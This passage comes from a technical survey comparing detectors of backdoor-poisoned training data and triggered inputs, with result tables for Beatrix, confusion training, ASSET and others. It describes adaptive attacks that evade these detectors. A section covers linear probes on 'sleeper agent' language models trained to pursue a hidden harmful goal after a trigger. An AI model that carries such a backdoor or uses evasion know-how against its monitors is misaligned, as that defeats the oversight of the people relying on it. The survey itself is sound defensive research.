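Beatrix is fast, taking about 35 microseconds per image. But a layer with 512 channels produces more than 500,000 numbers across four powers, and the defender sets the range for each using perhaps 30 images. Beatrix seems to work despite this small sample, since it still identified the target class with only eight clean images, or when five of the 30 were secretly poisoned.

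An attacker who controls training can weaken the signal by penalizing differences between the products of triggered and clean images. On CIFAR-10, a moderate penalty cut the detection rate to 51.7% at a 1% false-alarm rate and left the network's accuracy on clean images at 89.8%, only about four points below the same attack without a penalty. A stronger penalty cut the detection rate to 14.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 69.5%, a loss that Ma and colleagues emphasize. An attacker who only contributes data cannot add this penalty.

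### Beatrix on training sets

In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied Beatrix and several linear detectors to poisoned CIFAR-10 training sets. Each attack poisoned 5% of the whole set, and the defender had 250 clean images per class. The table gives detection rates for six of the ten attacks.

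| Attack | Spectral signatures | SCAn | Beatrix | Beatrix with changed training and whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 70.8% | 96.0% | 56.6% | 98.8% |
| Faintly blended picture | 32.9% | 99.2% | 5.0% | 99.8% |
| Correctly labeled poison | 40.5% | 100.0% | 2.2% | 99.9% |
| One source class | 42.3% | 100.0% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| Slight warping | 71.1% | 66.3% | 1.2% | 95.5% |
| Patch, each class sent to the next | 99.4% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 99.2% |

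Unmodified Beatrix (the fourth column) flagged about 5% of clean images in every attack. Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught about 5% of the poison, and Beatrix did no better in half of the ten attacks. SCAn caught at least 66% of the poison in nine of the ten, with almost no false alarms in eight of those nine. It missed the attack in the last row completely because it looks for one class that stands out from the others, and this attack poisons every class. For most of these attacks, a linear detector with access to the same clean images did far better than Beatrix.

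Spectral signatures also outperformed Beatrix in all ten attacks, but that comparison is harder to judge. In the nine attacks with a single target class, spectral signatures flagged only 4% to 6% of the whole training set. The original procedure would flag far more, because it removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples from every class. The version tested here may therefore have had help in identifying the target class.

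The last column shows what happened when Zhang, Zhu and colleagues changed the representation. They trained the network with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the training loss $\mathcal L$ low even after the worst small change $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \mathcal L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

They found that this strengthened the activations that respond most to the trigger. They then whitened the features with a covariance estimated from the clean images and from training images that looked clean. Against the blended trigger, Beatrix's detection rate rose from 5.0% to 27.1% with whitening alone, to 79.8% with the new training alone, and to 99.8% with both. The same two changes raised the detection rate of spectral signatures from 32.9% to 94.6%. Both detectors had failed largely because the trigger was too weak in the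 representation, and a different score would not have fixed that.

The changes did not help much when the backdoor was weak. With 0.1% of the set poisoned, attack success averaged only 31.8%, and no detector averaged more than 60% detection even after the new training.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested Beatrix with 30 clean images per class and usually less poison, and got very different results. The table gives their average detection rates, with false-alarm rates in brackets.

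| Data | Beatrix | Beatrix with sharpness-aware training | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% (3.9%) | 83.2% (5.0%) | 40.0% (0.0%) | 86.0% (3.1%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.4% (3.7%) | 68.8% (5.1%) | 65.9% (0.0%) | 65.6% (0.6%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53.7% (10.6%) | 77.8% (5.0%) | 65.7% (0.0%) | 66.1% (0.3%) |

On CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught 96% of the poison in a blended-trigger attack and all the poison in an attack with correct labels in the later study, compared with 5% and 2% in the earlier one. Sharpness-aware training improved Beatrix's CIFAR-10 average by only two points and made it worse against the blended trigger. Differences in layer, implementation or attack settings could explain the gap between the studies. Both groups were promoting their own methods, so neither had much reason to tune plain Beatrix carefully.

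SPECTRE, a linear detector, caught more of the poison on average than plain Beatrix on all three datasets and raised fewer false alarms. It used no clean images but was given the target class and the poison count. SCAn had the same clean images as Beatrix and caught more on average on two datasets. It caught at least 90% of the poison whenever it identified the target class and none otherwise. On CIFAR-10, where SCAn failed to identify the class in seven of twelve attacks, Beatrix was clearly better.

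Beatrix has also done poorly on a task that Ma and colleagues did not consider, which is assigning a class to every pixel of an image. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted it to this task by grouping images according to the class that covers the largest area. The adapted version was ineffective in a test with 100 clean and 100 poisoned images. This may be partly due to the adaptation, because a single class is a crude summary of such an image.

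### Rebuilding an example from clean data

Another approach is to try to rebuild each example from what clean data look like and measure how much the result differs from the original. An autoencoder learns to do this with two networks. An encoder $g$ compresses the example into a short code, and a decoder $h$ expands the code again. The defender trains both to minimize the error on clean examples and then scores a suspect example by

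$$e(x)=\lVert x-h(g(x))\rVert .$$

If both networks are linear and the code has $k$ numbers, the best solution is the projection onto the $k$ leading principal directions, and $e(x)$ is the ordinary residual. Nonlinear networks can learn a curved surface. On the parabola, an encoder could store only $x_1$ and a decoder could output $(x_1,\,x_1^2-1)$. Clean examples would then all have an error of 0, and triggered examples an error of 1.

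Training on clean data doesn't guarantee this outcome, because it determines the errors only where there are clean examples. If the code had two numbers instead of one, the autoencoder could copy any input exactly, including one with the trigger. Even with a one-number code, the encoder could recover $t$ from the second coordinate, as $\sqrt{x_2+1}$ with the sign of $x_1$, and clean errors would still be zero. But the triggered point (1, 1) would then come back as (1.41, 1), with an error of only 0.41. Two autoencoders with the same errors on clean data can therefore differ in how well they detect a trigger.

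A defender who lacks clean data could train the autoencoder on the suspect data. Rare poison contributes little to the average error, so a small autoencoder may never learn to reconstruct it, but a large one trained for long enough probably will.

An autoencoder can score training examples or live inputs, though the one Uddin and colleagues used repaired live inputs instead of scoring them. Training an autoencoder requires enough clean data that a defender with only a handful of images per class may be unable to use one.

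SCR, Yang and colleagues' own detector, applies the same idea to training sets with only 30 clean images per class. It rebuilds each representation as a weighted average of clean ones and takes the difference between the two. It then searches these differences for a shift $u$ that many examples in a class share, and examines only classes whose shift is unusually long compared with those of other classes. It scores each example in those classes by projecting its difference onto $u$.

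Yang and colleagues changed one part at a time and measured the average detection rate again.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual average of clean images (SCR) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Same mean for the whole class | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
| Mean of the five nearest clean images | 80.1% | 88.4% | 65.6% |
| Nearest clean image alone | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
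| SCR, scored by the length of the difference | 70.2% | 16.0% | 25.5% |

The second row is in effect a linear detector that uses the same clean images as SCR, because subtracting one mean from every example turns the score into a projection onto one fixed direction per class. Comparing it with SCR is therefore a better-controlled test of nonlinearity than comparing rival methods, and the nonlinear version performed better on all three datasets.

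The linear version may have done worse mainly because it failed to identify the target class. Its 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet is four ninths, the score it would get by catching all the poison in four of the nine attacks and none in the other five. It would catch none if the shift in the target class did not stand out enough for the detector to examine that class. If so, a defender who already suspected the right class might also get good results from the linear version.

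The last row points to a possible problem for autoencoders, because their reconstruction error is also a length. Unusual clean images can be as hard to reconstruct as poisoned ones. SCR avoids this problem by looking for a shift that many examples share, but, like the linear methods, it depends on the poison moving examples in a common direction.

### Nearest neighbours in every layer

A defender can compare each example with the nearest clean ones instead of learning a surface. If the clean examples lie close enough together, their neighbourhoods follow any curve. On the parabola, the triggered point (0, 0) is 0.87 from the curve, but the triggered point (2, 4) is only 0.23 away because the curve is steep there. Few clean examples lie in that region, so the gaps between them could easily be larger than the shift.

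*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares an input's neighbours in every layer of the network, so an input can stand out in some layers even if it looks normal in others. The detector screens inputs to the deployed network and needs at least two clean images per class. It builds on TED, an earlier method that ranks the clean images by their distance from the input.

1. In each layer, sort all the clean images by distance from the input and find the first one that belongs to the class the network predicts. Its position in the list is the input's rank.
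2. Estimate how far apart clean examples of a class usually are in that layer. This distance is the radius of a "tube" around the clean data.
3. If the nearest clean image of the predicted class is farther away than the radius, replace the rank with the worst possible one.
4. Collect the ranks from all layers into a list, and compute how far that list lies from the subspace that the lists of clean images occupy. Flag the input if the distance is too large.

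Suppose the defender has five clean images from each of ten classes, and the network labels a triggered car as a cat. In an early layer, the nearest clean images may be cars and trucks, with the first cat ranked fifteenth. In the last layer, a cat may rank first. A genuine cat would probably have another cat nearby well before the last layer, so its ranks across the layers would look different.

TED relies on ranks alone, which can fail in high-dimensional spaces because even an input far from all clean data has a nearest neighbour. If that neighbour is a cat, the input gets the best rank. TED++ adds steps 2 and 3, which are meant to catch such inputs. Step 4 applies the linear residual to ranks instead of activations, so all the nonlinearity is in the first three steps.

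The tube describes the clean data only roughly. In Le, Zhang and colleagues' main setting, its radius is the largest distance between any two images in the nearer half of a class's clean images. With five clean points at evenly spaced percentiles on the parabola, the radius near (0, 0) is 1.05 and the nearest clean point is 0.89 away, so the triggered point would count as inside the tube. More clean points would not change this, because the radius would still span half the class. TED++ therefore depends on combining weak evidence from many layers.

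It worked well with very little clean data. The table gives the average AUROC over nine attacks.

| Clean images per class | CIFAR-10, TED | CIFAR-10, TED++ | Traffic signs, TED | Traffic signs, TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The results for subtle triggers are mixed. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, TED++ reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.62 for TED, against a blended trigger that Qi and colleagues designed to keep poisoned and clean representations from separating. Le, Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two groups still separate in most layers. TED did better than TED++ against an ordinary blended trigger (0.99 versus 0.92) and slight warping (0.97 versus 0.92). All the CIFAR-10 values for the two methods are multiples of 0.0004, which suggests that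 each test used only 50 clean and 50 triggered images. At that size, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

On Tiny ImageNet, TED++ averaged 0.89 over four attacks, while a rival method, which amplifies activations and checks whether the prediction stays the same, averaged 0.82. The rival did better than TED++ on three of the attacks but worse than guessing on the fourth, where each trigger depends on the image and works for only one source class.

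TED++ computes a distance to every clean image in every layer, which takes a lot of computation in very deep networks. Le, Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a residual or a whitened distance that used the same clean images, so a linear test applied to every layer might do as well. They also did not test TED++ on training sets.

*FLARE* (2024) combines activations from several layers to screen training sets, without using any clean images. It looks for a subspace in which poisoned and clean examples separate. In its original tests on CIFAR-10, detection rates were close to 100% and false-alarm rates close to 0% on more than one network design. But Yang and colleagues measured average detection rates of only 41% on CIFAR-10, 53% on CIFAR-100 and 33% on Tiny ImageNet.

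Those averages combine near-complete successes with near-complete failures. On CIFAR-10, FLARE caught at least 97% of the poison in four attacks, 88% in one, and at most 7% in the other seven. In one of the failures it flagged half of the clean images and less than 1% of the poisoned ones, possibly because it separated the data into two groups and labeled the wrong one as poison.

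## Detectors trained to separate poison from clean data

The detectors described so far use a measure chosen in advance, such as a distance or a product of activations. A defender can instead train a network to tell poison from clean data. A trusted clean set can be enough for this, even without known examples of poison, because the network can learn to distinguish that set from the untrusted training data, and only the untrusted data contains poison.

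A defender can train a classifier to tell trusted images from suspect ones, using equal numbers of each. A clean image could have come from either collection, but a poisoned image could only have come from the suspect one. If 5% of the suspect images are poisoned, an ideal classifier gives a clean image a probability of 0.95/1.95 = 0.49 of being from the suspect collection, and a poisoned image a probability of 1. A real network might instead memorize which collection each image came from and label every suspect image as suspect, including the clean ones. Confusion training and ASSET, both unlabelled detectors, rely on this difference in probability and take precautions against memorization.

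### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues object that post-hoc detectors depend on how the attacked network represents the poison, which the attacker can influence. Their method, confusion training, deliberately ruins the network's ability to classify ordinary images but leaves the backdoor working.

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One contains suspect images with their given labels. The other contains trusted clean images with random wrong labels, which change at every step so that the network cannot memorize them.
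3. Give the wrongly labeled batch 19 times the weight of the suspect batch.
4. Rank all the suspect images by how well the network predicts their labels, keep the best-predicted half, and repeat steps 1 to 3 on that half. Later rounds keep 20%, 4%, 2% and finally 1% of the original set.
5. After the sixth round, look for classes in which the images that the network still fits form a group of their own. In those classes, flag every image whose given label the network still predicts.

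For clean photographs of cats, the suspect batch supports the label "cat" with a weight of 1, and the other batch supports the nine remaining labels with a total weight of 19. The best prediction under this training gives "cat" a probability of 5% and each other label 10.6%, so this weighting stops the network from labeling the photographs "cat". However, no wrongly labeled image contains a white square, so the network can still learn that a white square means "cat".

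With 43 kinds of traffic sign, the same weights would give the true label 5% and each wrong label 2.3%, so the true label would still have the largest share. The repeated rounds should help, because each one leaves fewer clean images to support the true labels.

Qi and colleagues used 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10. The images don't need correct labels, because the network from step 1 can supply them. The table gives detection rates, with false-alarm rates in brackets. In all but the first row, the attacker also adds the trigger to some images but keeps their correct labels, which makes poisoned and clean images mix in the representation.

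| Data and attack | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 100% (4.2%) | 100% (2.0%) | 100% (1.0%) |
| CIFAR-10, one source class | 25.3% (4.4%) | 100% (2.0%) | 100% (1.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive patch | 1.1% (4.5%) | 77.8% (2.0%) | 96.0% (2.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive blend | 51.6% (4.4%) | 90.2% (2.0%) | 96.2% (3.5%) |
| Traffic signs, one source class | 98.7% (25.3%) | 0% (5.5%) | 98.5% (2.4%) |
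| Traffic signs, adaptive patch | 64.7% (25.4%) | 0% (3.7%) | 94.2% (2.6%) |
| Traffic signs, adaptive blend | 43.4% (17.9%) | 0% (3.5%) | 98.3% (1.6%) |

Both linear detectors used the true poison fraction, which confusion training did not have. But SPECTRE's zero detection rates may reveal little about how well its scores separate poisoned from clean images, because Qi and colleagues let it remove images only from the half of the classes that looked most suspicious. If the target class fell in the other half, SPECTRE would catch nothing. SCAn also caught none of the single-source poison on CIFAR-10, where only 150 images were poisoned.

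Most of the images that confusion training flags are clean. Against the adaptive blend attack on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 144 poisoned images and about 1,750 clean ones. After Qi and colleagues deleted all the flagged images and retrained, the attack's success rate fell from 84.8% to 2.2%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 94.0% to 92.8%.

With only 250 clean images, confusion training's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 rose to between 2% and 21%, depending on the attack. Its detection rate stayed above 92% except against the adaptive patch attack, where it was 84.3%. The choice of network mattered more, since the method was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, even after Qi and colleagues tuned the settings for each design. They suspect the method needs a network that is easy to train.

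The method also worked outside CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, it caught at least 99.5% of the poison from three standard attacks and flagged 0.1% of clean images. On a malware-detection dataset of 600,000 Windows programs, it caught at least 99.8% of the poison and flagged 3% of clean programs. The method takes about twice as long to run as spectral signatures.

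Confusion training assumes that a network can still learn the backdoor after it has lost the ordinary features. Qi and colleagues tested this with an attack that makes the network label triggered images from each class as the next class, so the network must recognize the original class before it can give the attacker's answer. Detection fell to 86.6% against this attack, and it was 83.6% when the trigger was image rotation, which adds no foreign pattern.

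### A proof that uses only a linear classifier

Qi and colleagues also sketch a proof that confusion training works in a simplified case with a linear learner. The examples have many coordinates. One class has a raised average in the first $k$, the other has a raised average in the next $k$, and the trigger adds a constant to a third group of $k$. With two classes, a random wrong label is always the opposite label.

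Training on the suspect data gives weight to all three groups of coordinates. The wrongly labeled clean examples then push back the weights on the first two groups but have no consistent effect on the third. At some point the classifier matches the given labels on nearly all poisoned examples and contradicts them on nearly all clean ones. If training stops there, both error rates are exponentially small, but the defender would have to choose when to stop without seeing them.

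In this model, the detector for the target class is a threshold on a single projection, so it is linear in the sense used here. Confusion training therefore finds a direction, without relying on any relation between coordinates that a linear score would miss. The proof assumes that the trigger and the class signal use separate coordinates. If they shared coordinates, the wrong labels would erase both.

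### ASSET and its two opposing objectives

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, train a separate detector network with two objectives that cancel out on clean data. For an input $x$, let $f_1,\dots,f_K$ be the scores that the detector gives to $K$ classes, and let $\bar f$ be their average. The loss is the variance of the scores:

$$\mathcal L(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(f_i-\bar f)^2 .$$

The defender alternates between a step that lowers this loss on trusted clean images and a step that raises it on suspect images. The two steps roughly cancel on clean images because both collections contain them. Only the second step affects poisoned images, so their loss grows. The method doesn't need class labels, but when they are available, Pan and colleagues use ordinary prediction error as the loss in the second step because it works faster.

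A linear version shows how close this is to earlier methods. Suppose the detector had one output, $w^\top x$, with $w$ of length one and $x$ measured from the clean mean, and the loss were its square. Let $M_S$, $M_C$ and $M_P$ be the averages of $xx^\top$ over suspect, clean and poisoned examples. With a poison fraction of $e$, the two objectives together maximize

$$w^\top(M_S-M_C)\,w = e\,w^\top(M_P-M_C)\,w .$$

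This detector picks the direction in which poisoned examples lie farthest from the clean mean compared with clean ones. In the earlier example, the loud direction has variance 25, and 5% of the data is poison shifted by 5 along a quiet direction. The difference is 1.25 along the quiet direction and zero along the loud one, so this detector picks the quiet direction, unlike spectral signatures.

The linear version would still be fragile because, with 1,000 clean examples, the estimate of the variance in the high-variance direction has a standard error of about 1.1, nearly as large as the signal. SPECTRE's whitening reduces this problem because it compares the ratio of variances instead of their difference.

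The factor $e$ also shows why a single pair of objectives has trouble with rare poison. Pan and colleagues add that a large network trained for too long memorizes both the clean and the suspect data. They therefore place a second procedure inside the first. For each batch, a small network takes the outputs of a network trained on the suspect data and learns to tell clean images from suspect ones, like the classifier at the start of this section. The step that raises the loss then uses only the suspect images that stand out most. Against a patch trigger at 5% poison, this addition raised the detection rate from 39.0% to 99.5%.

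To set the final cut-off, the defender fits a bell curve to the half of the training images with the lowest loss and flags every image that is very unlikely under that curve. This assumes that less than half of the data is poisoned, but doesn't require knowing the exact fraction.

### How the trained detectors compare with Beatrix and the linear ones

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven other detectors on CIFAR-10, giving the same 1,000 clean images to each detector that could use them. The table gives detection rates for five of the seven attacks, with false-alarm rates in brackets. Poison fractions are shares of the whole training set.

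| Attack | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Beatrix | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 5% | 95.6% (2.9%) | 96.9% (0.3%) | 93.8% (1.8%) | 99.0% (3.7%) | 99.5% (0.6%) |
| Blended picture, 5% | 99.8% (2.6%) | 99.8% (2.6%) | 67.9% (3.0%) | 98.1% (4.5%) | 100% (0.0%) |
| Slight warping, 10% | 0.6% (16.6%) | 1.0% (16.6%) | 82.2% (0.5%) | 95.8% (2.6%) | 90.7% (8.1%) |
| Different trigger for each image, 1% | 0.0% (1.5%) | 80.2% (0.7%) | 73.4% (1.3%) | 96.6% (4.4%) | 95.6% (0.4%) |
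| Narcissus, 0.05% | 0.0% (0.1%) | 0.0% (0.1%) | 12.0% (2.0%) | 0.0% (5.5%) | 92.0% (0.3%) |
| Average of all seven | 51.9% (3.6%) | 68.2% (3.1%) | 70.4% (1.5%) | 83.5% (5.0%) | 95.8% (1.5%) |

ASSET's average detection rate is higher than confusion training's only because of the Narcissus attack. On the other six attacks, confusion training caught an average of 97.5% of the poisoned images and ASSET caught 96.4%, though confusion training flagged about three times as many clean images.

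The Narcissus attack keeps the labels correct and uses a trigger optimized to act like the features of the target class. Training on clean images with wrong labels makes the network ignore those features, and probably the trigger too. ASSET detected 23 of the 25 poisoned images, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 9.7%.

The zeros for spectral signatures are less informative. Judging by the false-alarm rates, Pan and colleagues removed 1.5 times the number of poisoned images from the whole training set, while Qi and colleagues removed that many from each class, capped at half the class. Ranking images from different classes together tends to put images from the most varied classes at the top. In Qi and colleagues' study, spectral signatures caught 87.2% of the warped poison but also flagged 48% of the clean images.

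Pan and colleagues did not test the adaptive patch or the adaptive blend, so their results don't show whether ASSET would match confusion training on poison designed to mix with clean data. When they varied the fraction of the training set that was poisoned, confusion training missed all the poison at 50% and, in a blended attack, more than a third of it at 20%. ASSET missed at most 17 images at every fraction they tested, from 0.05% to 50%.

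ASSET depends heavily on its trusted clean set, and more on the set's purity than its size. Ten clean images were enough to catch at least 98% of the poison in two standard attacks. When one of the 1,000 images in the clean set was poisoned, detection of the patch attack fell from 99.5% to 85.4%, and when ten were poisoned, it fell to 0.2%. On CIFAR-10, ASSET still worked with clean images from a similar dataset, CIFAR-100, but failed completely with images of traffic signs.

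An attacker who knew ASSET and the clean set could adjust the poison to look normal to the detector. This reduced ASSET's detection rate to between 36% and 98%, depending on the attack, but it often weakened the backdoor too. After the flagged data was removed and the network retrained, only one of the seven adjusted attacks succeeded more than half the time. When the defender used a different network design from the one the attacker had prepared for, ASSET detected at least 83% of the poison, but in one of those tests it also flagged 47% of the clean images.

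### Training without labels and training from an existing network

In self-supervised learning, a network first learns from unlabeled images, for example by giving two altered copies of one picture similar representations. A small labeled set then trains the last layer. If the poison is among the unlabeled images, a detector can't examine one class at a time, so the poison is a smaller share of the data it examines, and differences between classes add to the clean variation.

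Pan and colleagues adapted the older detectors to this setting and tested three attacks on CIFAR-10. Only one worked well, with a success rate of 81.4%. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE caught about 1% of its poison or less, while Beatrix caught 73.4% and ASSET caught 97.4%. The other two attacks succeeded on less than 10% of triggered images, and no detector except ASSET caught more than 10% of their poison. Confusion training can't run in this setting because it needs labels for the suspect data.

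In transfer learning, the developer starts from a network someone else trained and tunes either all of it or only the last layer. Pan and colleagues tested two attacks in each case, again on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Average detection rate | Range over four attacks | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 46.7% | 11.6% to 82.3% | 15.6% |
| SPECTRE | 70.4% | 53.6% to 85.1% | 11.3% |
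| Beatrix | 58.5% | 13.1% to 89.6% | 14.5% |
| Confusion training | 63.8% | 0% to 94.6% | 5.3% |
| ASSET | 97.2% | 95.2% to 99.2% | 0.5% |

Pan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to pretraining, which leaves poisoned and clean images closer together in the representation than training from scratch does. On CIFAR-10, confusion training flagged no images when the trigger was blended and only the last layer was tuned. On a second image dataset, it caught 98.7% of the poisoned images in the same kind of test and 94.0% on average, close to ASSET's 96.8%. Its failure on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due to the settings used.

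The linear detectors had some success in transfer learning. Against the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, with only the last layer tuned, SPECTRE caught 74.4% of the poison and spectral signatures caught 53.6%. A fixed representation makes detection harder for these methods but not impossible.

### Classifiers trained on invented triggers

A defender can also create poisoned examples by adding made-up triggers to clean images, then train a classifier to separate them from clean images. The classifier still learns from labelled data, although the poisoned examples are synthetic. It can succeed only if real triggers leave traces similar to those of the made-up ones.

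*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) looks for traces of backdoor triggers in an image's frequencies. Any image is a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns, from smooth ones that change slowly to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Many triggers left strong traces in the fine patterns, which have little weight in natural images.

An example with two neighboring pixels shows why. The smooth pattern measures their sum and the fine pattern their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. In most of a photograph, neighboring pixels are nearly equal, so their difference is small. Brightening one pixel by 4 changes both measurements by 2.8, which is conspicuous in the fine one. Brightening both pixels by 4 changes the smooth measurement by 5.7 and leaves the fine one unchanged.

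Qi and colleagues ran the pretrained frequency detector on their poisoned training sets. The detector doesn't use the labels or a network trained on the suspect data, so its score for an image doesn't depend on the fraction of the data that is poisoned.

| Trigger | Caught on CIFAR-10 | Caught on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% |
| Patch, one source class | 100% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 90.7% | 93.6% |
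| Adaptive blend | 78.0% | 79.7% |
| Adaptive patch | 65.3% | 69.2% |
| Fence-like wave | 41.0% | 63.5% |
| Slight warping | 6.1% | 33.9% |
| False alarms without any poison | 0.8% | 34.4% |

The detector works well on sharp-edged triggers and poorly on smooth ones. On traffic signs, it flagged a third of the clean images as poisoned, probably because it was trained on clean images from a different dataset. On these images, it detected warping triggers no better than chance.

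The warping attack also warps another 10% of the images but keeps their correct labels, and these count as clean. Under this attack on CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 10.8%, so the detector probably flagged almost all of these extra images and hardly any of the poisoned ones. In WaNet's original design, the extra images are warped with random noise, which would produce the fine-scale traces that the smoothly warped poison lacks.

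These results don't show that a frequency detector has to be nonlinear. The weight of each wave pattern $b_i$ in an image is a projection, $b_i^\top x$. A defender could add up the squares for the fine patterns,

$$s(x)=\sum_{i\in\text{fine}}(b_i^\top x)^2,$$

which is a linear detector in the sense used here. If the patterns are perpendicular and have length one, it is also the squared residual of the image when the smooth patterns serve as the clean subspace. A smooth trigger is then simply a trigger inside that subspace. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* goes on to construct triggers of this kind, which leave no visible trace in the high frequencies and still work. A linear classifier trained on the same wave-pattern weights and the same synthetic images would be the right control for measuring how much the trained detector gains from nonlinearity.

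### Linear probes on backdoored language models

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. In 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", language models that its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then pursue a harmful hidden goal. The probes predict when a deployed model is about to switch to that goal, but they don't detect poisoned examples in a training set.

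The researchers fit the probes on generic contrast pairs rather than triggered inputs. One such pair is a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the activations for the two answers gives a direction, and the probe scores a new input by its projection onto that direction. The probes achieved AUROC above 0.99 and also performed well across several base models and triggers.

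A contrast pair is a kind of label, but it marks the idea of danger rather than the presence of a trigger. The probes are therefore unlabelled detectors by the definition used here, even though a person supplied the meaning of the direction. A backdoor will not necessarily move activations along that direction. If the hidden behavior were misreading a traffic sign, for example, a question about danger would probably be of little use.

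Anthropic published its work on detecting sleeper agents in a format meant for early-stage research. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) later trained probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-playing scenarios, to test whether they generalize to realistic settings. They caution that the sleeper agents may have been easy to detect because they were too simple. Other researchers have reported that simple probes do not generalize to deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

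The probes still help separate the effect of labels from the effect of nonlinearity. They show that projecting onto one fixed direction can detect a backdoor almost perfectly if the defender can find that direction. Labels are one way to find it, and the simplified proof for confusion training describes another. A linear score fitted on the same labels might therefore have matched the telemetry classifier.

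However, a linear detector can still perform poorly when trained with labels, as it did on Wang and colleagues' traffic signs. A much better detector would have to use nonlinear relations in that representation, if the representation contains the information needed to separate poison from clean data at all.

Results from confusion training and ASSET suggest that training a network for detection can matter more than either property. Both methods beat the linear detectors without any examples labeled as poison, but they also used clean images and changed the network whose outputs they scored. Running a linear version of each method with the same clean images would isolate the effect of nonlinearity.

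### What cryptography rules out

Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector exists whenever no input could be both poisoned and clean. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\tfrac12\,(1-V),$$

where $V$ is the total variation distance between their distributions. It is 1 when they don't overlap, so the error can be zero. The argument of Khaddaj and colleagues concerns the opposite case, in which a backdoor looks exactly like a natural feature. But even where the distributions don't overlap, the formula only shows that a perfect detector exists. Finding or running it could take longer than any defender has.

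*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that this can happen when someone else trains the model. The proofs use the standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems. The two main results differ in what the defender can inspect.

If the defender can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, a malicious trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any model using a digital signature scheme, a method that lets the holder of a secret key produce signatures that others can check but not forge. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. A defender who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature, which the scheme is assumed to prevent.

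In the second, the defender can inspect the architecture, weights and training data and still can't tell that the model has a backdoor. This result covers only certain learning methods based on random features, in which the network computes many randomly chosen functions of the input and training determines how to combine them. The attacker can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

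The result applies to both linear and nonlinear detectors, including those trained on labels from other attacks. But the proofs assume that the attacker controls the training, or at least its randomness. The training data can be entirely clean, so there may be no poisoned examples to find. The proofs therefore don't show whether an attacker who only contributes data can always avoid detection when the defender trains the network with honestly chosen random numbers.
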